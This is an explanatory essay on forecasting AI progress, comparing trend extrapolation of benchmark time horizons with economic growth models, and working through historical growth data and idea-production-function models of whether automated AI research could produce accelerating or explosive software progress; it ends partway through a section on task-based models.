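# Forecasting AI Progress: Growth Models and Measurements of Current Performance

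## What are the two ways of forecasting AI progress?

Forecasting AI progress means estimating when AI systems will reach a given level of ability and how quickly they will improve. One way is to ask experts, but their answers vary widely with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116, although the two milestones sound similar.

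Two other approaches start from measurable quantities instead of opinions. In trend extrapolation, a forecaster fits a curve to the measured performance of AI systems and extends it into the future. A growth model is a set of equations describing how the inputs and past results of innovation determine its future pace. Economists devised growth models to explain why economies grow, and researchers have since applied them to AI.

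The difference is easiest to see on a single question: when will an AI do a month-long research project unaided?

Trend forecasters usually measure progress with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that they can compare this year's systems with last year's. A single benchmark stops being informative once systems get nearly everything right, and according to Sarma and colleagues that often happens within two years of its release. Forecasters therefore like measures that leave more room for improvement, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one score, and the time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%.

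The evaluation organisation METR (2026) found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. Suppose the horizon is now 16 hours. Reaching a working month, or about 160 hours, would require a tenfold increase, which is 3.3 doublings. That would take about 23 months at the slower rate and 10 months at the faster one. Chan and colleagues extend the faster trend and project a horizon of several months by mid-2028.

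This calculation doesn't explain why the horizon grows. The forecaster treats AI development as a black box and assumes that whatever has sustained the trend will sustain it a while longer. If all one knows about a trend is that it has lasted T years, a common rule of thumb puts the chance that it lasts another t years at T/(T + t). A seven-year-old trend then has a 7/9 chance, or 78%, of lasting two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner. The latter figure appears in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*.

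A growth modeller studies the causes of the trend. The horizon rose because companies bought more computing power and researchers found better methods, and neither has to continue at the old rate. The modeller therefore asks whether investors will keep paying for ever larger data centres, whether the remaining improvements are harder to find, and whether AI systems will take over enough of the research to speed it up. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which better AI enlarges the effective research workforce, which then produces still better AI. They also describe several frictions that slow this loop: ideas get harder to find, experiments use scarce computing power, some tasks are hard to automate, and some steps take time regardless of the number of researchers, such as training runs that can last three months or more. A growth model assigns numbers to these forces and calculates which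 are strongest, chiefly through an equation for research progress called the idea production function.

Growth models are "higher-level" because they describe the process of innovation as a whole and not any particular AI system. A typical one has terms for research effort and accumulated knowledge, but none for a specific system such as OpenAI's GPT-6 or for how a neural network learns.

### The inputs to AI progress

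Compute means the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. Developers use experiment compute to test research ideas and then training compute to make a model.

Software efficiency expresses how much less compute a given level of ability needs than it did at some reference date. If developers can match last year's model with a third of last year's compute, software efficiency has tripled. Multiply training compute by software efficiency and the result is effective compute, a single number for how much better-equipped today's developers are than those of the reference date. (Usage varies. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) the same phrase means the research work that a stock of chips can supply when AI systems run on it.)

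Estimates of how fast effective compute grows differ a good deal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a figure of about tenfold a year, which it presents as conservative. Training compute accounts for a factor of about four, and software for roughly 2.5. But Chan and colleagues assume that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. Combined with the same fourfold growth in training compute, that would make effective compute grow about 25-fold a year.

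Growth modellers describe how strongly an input affects an output using an elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when the input rises by one percent. For example, if the elasticity of software progress with respect to research labour is 0.5, one percent more labour yields about half a percent more progress per year, and twice the labour yields 2^0.5 ≈ 1.41 times as much.

This matters for interpreting claims about uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the output of human researchers. With an uplift of 2, a laboratory's staff do as much work as twice as many people would without AI. Under the elasticity just assumed, this increases progress by 41% rather than doubling it, because the other inputs, including experiment compute, have stayed the same.

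A growth modeller can use these terms to forecast when AI will be able to complete the month-long project. This illustration assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute doubles the time horizon three times. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the horizon doubles every four months and rises from 16 to 160 hours in about 13 months. If spending on chips stalls and training compute stays flat, effective compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the same rise takes 33 months. If training compute keeps growing and AI assistance doubles the pace of software progress, the yearly software factor becomes 2.5², or 6.25, effective compute grows 25-fold a year, and the rise takes nine or ten months. A trend forecaster with the same data up to today would make the same forecast in all three cases.

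### Exponential, superexponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the dispute about how fast AI will progress is about the shape of the growth curve. Under exponential growth, a quantity rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time is constant. Under superexponential growth, the percentage rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is a type of superexponential growth that, taken literally, reaches infinity at a finite date.

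In the table below, quantity A doubles every year. Quantity B's first doubling also takes a year, but each later doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before.

| Size (start = 1) | A gets there after | B's latest doubling took | B gets there after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| 4 | 2 years | 0.75 years | 1.75 years |
| 8 | 3 years | 0.56 years | 2.31 years |
| 16 | 4 years | 0.42 years | 2.73 years |
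| 32 | 5 years | 0.32 years | 3.05 years |
| 1,024 | 10 years | 27 days | 3.77 years |
| about 1 million | 20 years | a day and a half | 3.99 years |

B's doubling times, in years, form the series 1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ and so on. Call the total S. Multiplying every term by 0.75 gives the same series without its first term, so 0.75 × S = S − 1, and S = 4. Any number of doublings therefore takes less than four years, so B exceeds any finite size before the fourth year ends. B grows by 100% in the first year, 166% in the second and 431% in the third.

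*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes an early model of this kind, which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff built in 1985. In the model, AI systems do the research that keeps computer chips doubling in speed. Each doubling makes the AI systems twice as fast, so the next takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the total again approaches four years. Doubling times in the table shrink more gradually than in Solomonoff's model, at a rate close to a current estimate. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research, and nothing held it back, including compute, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, then after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

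No real quantity becomes infinite, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects one to. He treats the date at which the model reaches infinity as a sign that the model must stop fitting reality before then, for instance because each round of improvement takes some minimum time. A hyperbola may still be the best description of the years before the model stops fitting.

Not every superexponential curve reaches infinity at a particular date. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after that, and so on. It eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. A rising growth rate therefore shows that growth is faster than exponential over the period in question, but not whether anything like B's fourth year lies ahead.

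The shapes are also hard to tell apart early on. A and B complete their first doubling at the same moment and their second only three months apart, a gap that noisy measurements could easily hide. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the time-horizon data much better than a hyperbola for models released from 2019 to March 2025. Doubling has been faster since 2024, so whether growth is exponential or hyperbolic is less settled than this result suggests.

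### What each approach needs

A growth modeller needs a mechanism that stays the same over the forecast period, and parameters (the fixed numbers in the equations, such as elasticities) known well enough to be useful. The second requirement is harder to meet. Sarma and colleagues examine a model that the researcher Tom Davidson published in 2023 to estimate how much AI would speed up AI research. They conclude that its output depends mostly on the assumed rate and ceiling of automation, for which there is little evidence. They also consider it a strength of such models that the assumptions are explicit, so a critic can change one and see how the forecast date changes.

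Forecasting from a trend requires both a steady trend and a valid measure, one that tracks the ability in question. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* that straight lines on graphs often do continue for another year or two. But it is hard to know which height of the line corresponds to the event one cares about. For example, a 160-hour time horizon means that an AI would succeed about half the time at self-contained, mostly software-related tasks of that length. A month of research also involves choosing the problem and noticing when it was the wrong one, so the 160-hour horizon and the ability to do a month of research might arrive years apart or nearly together.

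The shape of a trend can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the usual rating for players. But Elo is a logarithmic measure of playing strength, and the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that AI progress is linear or accelerating is therefore hard to interpret unless the scale is specified.

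Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but a poor one for tasks that it cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend. Erdil would forecast those tasks from their intrinsic difficulty, using the human brain as a guide to the resources they require. The month-long project falls between these two cases, because AI systems already complete many shorter pieces of research work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

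Transformative change, meaning change on the scale of the industrial revolution, is the hardest thing for both approaches to forecast. Forecasters often define it as world output growing more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would double in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at the roughly 3% growth of recent decades. Nobody has observed an economy like that, or a research field in which machines do all the work. Trend forecasters have to assume that a curve measured while humans ran the research will keep its shape once machines do it. Growth modellers have equations for the new situation, but, as Chan and colleagues point out, economists have checked those equations only against growth of a few percent a year.

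## Does the history of world economic growth point to another acceleration?

World output grows by about 3% a year, but for most of history it grew far more slowly. Davidson (2021) reports in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If that pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within a few decades.

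The record since 1900 is evidence against another acceleration. In the richest countries, output per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year. The oldest growth models applied to the future of AI are attempts to explain the long acceleration, and some imply that it is over while others imply that it is not.

### More people, more ideas

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 2,000 years of population estimates. The extended curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Roodman (2020) remarks in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that the choice of day was probably a joke. Population soon stopped following the curve. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

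However, the curve was based on serious reasoning. A population can grow exponentially without contact between its members. For example, two isolated towns that each grow 1% a year also grow 1% a year combined. But people copy each other's inventions, so the growth rate may depend on how many people there are.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) turned this idea into an economic model with two main assumptions. The first is that a person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on the size of the population, and that everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people then produce twice as many usable inventions. If p is population and k is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate k·p.

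The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus: whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. Better technology therefore leads to more people, not richer ones. Kremer writes output as A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, α is less than 1 and the amount of land is fixed. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). For it to stay at subsistence while A rises, population has to grow 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

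population growth rate = k·p / (1−α).

The growth rate is proportional to population, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

Kremer's data roughly fit this prediction until the 1960s. Between 10,000 BCE and 1960, estimated population rose about 750-fold, from 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years and found that technology and population grew faster in those that started with more people. This supports the model because a worldwide trend unrelated to population wouldn't produce such differences. The model doesn't imply that populous countries should grow faster today, since technology now crosses borders.

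The acceleration also doesn't depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. Kremer considers a variant in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology, which is a shrinking percentage of the total as technology improves. Growth still accelerates, but more gently, because the population growth rate rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population instead of in proportion to it.

### Hanson's sequence of eras

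In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fits world output since two million BCE with three eras of exponential growth, each at its own rate, rather than with a hyperbola.

| Era | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 144 times |

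Farming displaced hunting abruptly, around 4900 BCE, because the two competed for land and labour. The transition from farming to industry was much more gradual because each helped the other. A new era can also begin long before its effects are visible in total world output. Hanson points out that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took around a century to double.

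If the next era brought a similar speed-up, by a factor of 144 or 246, the doubling time of world output would fall from 6.3 years to 2.3 or 1.3 weeks. Hanson's dates for the start of that era are less consistent. If each era ends after world output has grown by a similar factor, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. A different way of counting doublings gives 2067 or 2075.

Hanson tested the method by refitting the model to data that stopped in 1900. The estimated doubling time for industry hardly changed, at 6.4 years, but the date at which industry became dominant moved from 2020 to 2060. Hanson concludes that the method estimates growth rates better than dates. Even the growth rates deserve caution, because they come from two economic transitions (plus a comparison with the evolution of animal brains), and because the world economy, which took 19 years to double between 2000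 and 2019, has not approached the model's 6.3-year doubling time for the present era.

### Roodman's model and its explosion date

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, returns to the smooth curve with better statistics. The data are estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, it rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The central equation is

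dy/dt = s·y^(1+B),

where y is output, s sets the general pace and B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s·y^B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's basic model. Any value above zero leads to infinity at a finite date.

Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

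The explosion date follows from B and the current growth rate alone. Since g = s·y^B, the growth rate rises B times as fast, in percentage terms, as output does. Output rises at rate g, so dg/dt = B·g². It follows that 1/g falls by exactly B every year:

d(1/g)/dt = −(dg/dt)/g² = −B.

Growth becomes infinite when 1/g reaches zero, which happens after 1/(B·g) years. At 3% growth, 1/g is 33.3. If it falls by 0.55 a year, it reaches zero after about 61 years, or around 2080 if the count starts in 2019. Growth would take 30 years to rise from 3% to 6%, but only 24 more to reach 30%.

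This calculation leaves out chance. Roodman adds it with a second equation:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW.

Here δ allows for steady losses, such as forgotten skills, and dW is a random shock at each instant, scaled by σ. Each shock affects all later growth. In one simulated history, for example, the wheel might arrive a thousand years early, and later developments would come sooner too. Roodman chose the form of the random term mainly because it makes the equation solvable, and acknowledges that it may misstate how random history has been.

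Roodman then found the parameter values that make the recorded series most probable and used them to simulate 10,000 histories starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable, but the probability that an economy simulated from 2019 onward never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. The median explosion year is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

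That is more than 30 years earlier than the 2080 calculated above, although B is the same. The difference lies in the growth rate. Roodman's equation derives growth from the size of the economy and ignores how fast it has been growing lately. With the fitted values (s = 0.000147, B = 0.552) and 2019 output of 73,640 billion dollars, it gives

g = 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 0.07,

or 7% a year. Actual growth in 2019 was about 3%. At 7%, the formula 1/(B·g) gives 25 years and an explosion in 2044, close to Roodman's median. The 2047 date therefore assumes an economy that was already growing more than twice as fast as the real one.

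The model also fits earlier periods badly. Roodman fitted it to the data before a given date and checked where the next figure fell among the simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random instead of clustering. The industrial revolution was more abrupt than the model's smooth curve predicts, and growth since then has been steadier.

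Roodman takes infinite output as a sign that the economy is less stable than standard theory suggests, not as a forecast. This instability could push output up or down. When Roodman adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output rises sharply and then collapses to almost nothing.

### Why growth stopped accelerating

Davidson offers an explanation for the steady growth since 1900. In Kremer's loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas raise output, and more output supports more people. The last link broke around 1880, when people in the leading economies began having fewer children as they became richer, a change economists call the demographic transition. These economies could still use their output to fund more machines and research, but without a matching rise in population, that was not enough to make growth accelerate. Additional machines are worth less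 when there is nobody to operate them, and new ideas take more and more research to find.

In an equation from the economist Charles Jones, which Kremer discusses, technology improves according to dA/dt = k·p·A^φ, where p is population and φ below 1 means that each further percentage gain requires more research effort. If the population grows at a constant rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1−φ). With φ at 0.5 and population growing 1% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. If population stops growing, technological growth gradually falls towards zero. But if population rises with output, as it did before 1880, n itself increases and growth can accelerate. The growth model in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones 1999) reproduces both the thousands of years in which living standards hardly rose and the sharp increase that followed.

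AI could restore the feedback loop if it substituted closely enough for human labour in both production and research. A richer economy can build more computers and run more AI systems on them, even if people don't have more children. In Davidson's new loop, more ideas lead to more output, more output to more AI systems, and more AI systems to more ideas.

Roodman gives a simple example of how such a loop accelerates. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Output quadruples, because there are twice as many inputs and each is used twice as productively. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation each input rises from 2 units to 6, and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. The example assumes that investment buys technology at a constant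 price. Whether AI research could keep accelerating as ideas get harder to find depends on the returns to research effort, discussed in the next section.

Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and considers several objections to predicting it. Such growth is far outside anything on record, and a few tasks that machines cannot do might hold back the rest of the economy. Experts also don't expect it. In the most comprehensive survey Davidson found, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. This evidence is limited because the organisers showed respondents growth rates only for 1900 to 2000 and did not ask about AI or extreme outcomes.

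Davidson concludes that explosive growth this century is plausible but far from certain. Stagnation is also plausible. If AI does not replace researchers and population growth keeps slowing, the number of researchers will grow more slowly, and technology will advance more slowly as a result.

### How much can the ancient data show?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found very little historical evidence for hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but a single transition at that time explains the evidence at least as well as a trend going back ten thousand years. Many of the early figures are close to guesses. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

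In Kremer's table, whether population growth accelerated before 1500 depends on the estimate for the year 1. The table puts population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rises from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million, growth instead falls from 0.042% to 0.034%. The dataset that Roodman uses to weight the observations gives an uncertainty of 75% in either direction for that year.

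Part of the smoothness of the output curve comes from Roodman's assumptions about early incomes. He sets income at $400 a person in 10,000 BCE and, where estimates are missing before 1500, assumes that income rose in step with population.

In reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but thought that without them the answer depends mostly on which hypothesis was more plausible beforehand. Separate eras require more free parameters than one continuous process, and after 1500, where the data are better, growth did accelerate continuously. The second point is weaker, because a single transition spread over three centuries would look much the same.

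Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether growth is proportional to output (B = 1). An explosion only requires B to be above zero. Roodman also conceded that growth may well have accelerated in bursts.

Roodman tested how errors in the early data would affect the results. Multiplying or dividing the early figures, by as much as 2.7 for the oldest, changed B only to 0.62 or 0.49 and the median explosion year to 2043 or 2050. The overall acceleration is therefore robust to errors that all go in the same direction. But the test can't show whether growth between the data points was smooth or came in jumps. Roodman's formal statistical comparison doesn't settle this either, because it rejects only constant exponential growth, which Garfinkel doesn't defend.

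Garfinkel's objection therefore holds for the period before 1500. Holden Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems fair. If growth accelerated in separate episodes, another could still follow, and Hanson's version of that history implies a much sharper acceleration than Roodman's. If there was only one episode, though, history gives less reason to expect a second.

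### Can these models date an acceleration caused by AI?

The case that AI could accelerate growth can be made without the ancient data. Davidson notes that many models designed to explain steady twentieth-century growth also predict explosive growth once capital can substitute for labour very effectively. In the long record, growth rates have also changed by a factor of a hundred before. Together these are good reasons not to dismiss growth of 30% a year as absurd or assume that growth must stay at 3%.

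They are not good reasons to believe any particular date. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, fits another accelerating curve to population and economic data, and that curve reaches infinity around 2052. The table compares this date with those from similar curves. Hanson's entry is a hyperbola he fitted only for comparison with the three eras.

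| Curve | Fitted to | Explosion date |
|---|---|---|
| von Foerster and colleagues | population | 2026 |
| Hanson | world output | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population and economic data | 2052, give or take 10 years |
| Roodman | world output up to 2000 | 2031 (median) |
| Roodman | world output up to 2019 | 2047 (median) |
| Roodman | population up to 2019 | 2175 (median) |

Roodman's two results for world output are the most useful to compare because they use the same method. Adding 19 years of data moved the predicted explosion back by 16 years, so it was only three years closer in 2019 than in 2000. When Roodman replaced the series up to 2000 with one by the economist Brad De Long, the median predicted date was 2022.

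None of these curves includes a term for AI. If Davidson is right about the demographic transition, they describe a feedback loop that stopped working around 1880, and they could at most suggest how growth might behave if AI restored it. How soon AI could do enough human work to restore the loop depends on how quickly AI improves, which can't be estimated from historical data on world output.

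## How does a growth model predict acceleration from AI research?

AI research contains a smaller version of the feedback loop that once linked population to ideas. AI systems help to write better software, and better software makes them more productive at research. The loop needs no extra people and, in theory, no extra chips. It speeds up if, as software improves, the AI workforce grows faster than the amount of work each further improvement takes.

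### Research by people alone

Most modellers begin with the idea production function that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

Here A is software efficiency, dA/dt is its rate of improvement, and E is research effort. This is the Jones equation from the discussion of economic history, with E in place of population and 1−β in place of φ. It also adds λ, the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. Modellers usually set λ below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and have to coordinate.

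The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli gives examples of gains that AI researchers could make only once, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows the effect on the growth rate:

growth rate of A = E^λ / A^β.

If the number of researchers stays the same, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, software that took 4.5 months to double would take 9 months to double again and 18 months to double a third time.

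For software to keep improving at a steady percentage rate, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β. This requires

growth rate of software = (λ/β) × growth rate of effort.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. When effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so r is also the number of times software doubles when cumulative effort doubles. If r is 1.39, software can keep doubling every 4.5 months only if research effort doubles about every six months. Effort would then nearly quadruple each year, and no company can hire people at that rate for long.

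### What changes when AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better software halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Effort is then proportional to software efficiency, or E = k·A, where k is a constant. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · (k·A)^λ = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β),

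and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is smaller than β, so that r is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant and progress is exponential. If λ is larger, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. The equation then has the same form as Roodman's for world output, with λ−β in place of B, and its solution is a hyperbola.

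Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double software efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need 4.5 months, so progress is slowing.

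But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the pair finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed kept rising by half each time, every doubling would take three quarters as long as the last, and the toy model would reach infinity after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates when each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before.

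The equation E = k·A is easiest to defend when better software makes AI cheaper to run. Better software can also make AI cheaper to train, but developers usually spend that saving on a more capable system rather than on more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues keep the equation by assuming that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to these gains, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

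### How quickly could progress accelerate?

The 17 months that Chan and colleagues give for a tenfold speed-up follow from this equation. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research, they arrive at λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long. A tenfold pace requires log₂(10)/0.39 ≈ 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, these take

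4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

By then, AI developers would make as much progress in about five weeks as they would in a year at today's pace. The model reaches infinity about two months later, because the series sums to 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or roughly 19 months.

If β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.70, r is 0.69, which is below the threshold. Each doubling then takes 2^0.31, or 1.24, times as long as the last. The table compares these cases with steady growth and with a human workforce that never grows. In every column, the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

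| Software efficiency (start = 1) | AI research, r = 1.39 | AI research, r = 1 | AI research, r = 0.69 | Fixed human workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 4 | 7.9 | 9 | 10.1 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 10.6 | 13.5 | 17.0 | 31.8 |
| 16 | 12.6 | 18 | 25.6 | 69 |
| 32 | 14.1 | 22.5 | 36.2 | 143 |
| 512 | 17.3 | 40.5 | 111 | about 200 years |

After 17 months, software efficiency has risen about 500-fold if r is 1.39. If r is 0.69, it has risen eightfold, and the pace of progress has fallen to about half its starting value. Even with this slowdown, AI researchers make far more progress than a fixed human workforce would, because the number of AI researchers keeps growing.

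The ratio r = λ/β determines whether progress accelerates, but the 17-month figure also depends on the difference λ−β, which determines how quickly it does. A λ of 1.40 is unusually high, and means that doubling research effort more than doubles the pace of progress. Ord, like most modellers, takes 1 as the upper limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, set λ at 0.6. They also assume that experiment compute, which stays fixed in their model, accounts for half of the research input, so AI labour has an effective exponent of 0.3.

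If the exponent is 0.3 and β is reduced to keep r at 1.39, the difference shrinks from 0.39 to 0.08. Progress then takes about six years, instead of 17 months, to become ten times as fast. Historical growth rates of software and research effort give the ratio but not the difference, so they are better evidence about whether progress would accelerate than about how quickly it would do so.

### Adding up the feedback loops

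AI labour is only one input to research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents the research process as a graph. Each point is a quantity, such as software efficiency, AI capabilities or experiment compute. An arrow runs from each input to whatever it helps produce, and the strength of the arrow is an elasticity.

Suppose that 1% better software makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable systems speed up the improvement of software by 0.5%. Following both arrows, 1% better software speeds up its own improvement by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. There is also a direct arrow from software to its own improvement, because past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. If its strength is 0.4 as well, the total is 0.8. The general rule is to multiply the elasticities along each loop, add up the loops and compare the total with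 one:

direct effect + (software → capabilities) × (capabilities → software improvement) > 1.

The threshold is one because the growth rate, dA/dt divided by A, increases only if dA/dt rises by a larger percentage than A. With a total of 0.8, the growth rate falls. If AI systems became more useful in research and the last arrow strengthened from 0.5 to 0.9, the total would be 0.4 + 0.72 = 1.12, and progress would accelerate. In the standard model, which is a special case, the direct effect is 1 − β and the second loop has strength λ, so progress accelerates if 1 − β + λ > 1, or λ > β.

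This method requires only an estimate of how strongly each quantity currently responds to the others, not the full equation for AI research. Bottlenecks weaken these responses. If people still have to choose the experiments, or if compute for experiments runs short, smarter AI systems add less to progress, and a total above one can fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the loops are still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but are getting stronger.

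Other feedback loops depend on revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. When several quantities accumulate at once, the sum is more complicated, but the threshold is still one. These loops are slower than the software loop because data centres take time to build, but they can keep the software loop going if a shortage of compute would otherwise stop it.

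An acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they repeatedly halve the compute that process uses, the total falls from 100 units to 75, then 62.5, but never below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues think such temporary accelerations are likely, since AI will probably be better at improving some parts of training than others. They expect the largest gains where results are easy to check.

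### Full automation, acceleration and explosion

In growth models, automating AI research does not always lead to an intelligence explosion. In the table's r = 0.69 column, progress slows down even though AI does all the research. The mathematician I. J. Good was more certain in 1965, when he argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work could design still better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

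Cunningham and colleagues distinguish three ideas that are often confused. Research is fully automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not companies replace their staff. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI keeps speeding up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. An "intelligence explosion" occurs when capabilities reach infinity at a finite date, which can happen only in a mathematical model. Most other researchers use the phrase more loosely. Chan and colleagues, for example, use it to mean that AI compresses years of progress into months or less.

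Self-sustaining acceleration doesn't guarantee an explosion in either sense. It may end soon, or be too slow to compress years of progress into months. Growth may also stay faster than exponential without reaching infinity, as in Ord's equation dA/dt = A·log(A). The growth rate in this equation rises more slowly with A than in any accelerating version of the standard model.

Ord also shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, far less than a long training run takes today.

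One answer is to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Forethought suggests that if training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer could make each run a third as long and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better system. When Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, the results hardly changed.

Acceleration could also be confined to a narrow set of abilities. The software loop requires AI that is good at improving software, but it doesn't require skill in medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding too, because results in those fields are easy to check. A lack of data could still limit progress elsewhere. Measured software efficiency would then accelerate without a similar change in AI's contribution to the economy.

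### Cheaper work and new abilities

The standard model treats a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. Ord therefore argues that it describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli objects that this assumption implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

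Tadepalli's alternative divides AI research into many tasks. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Efficiency also includes the quality of the work, so an AI that writes better code with the same compute has become more efficient, not more capable.

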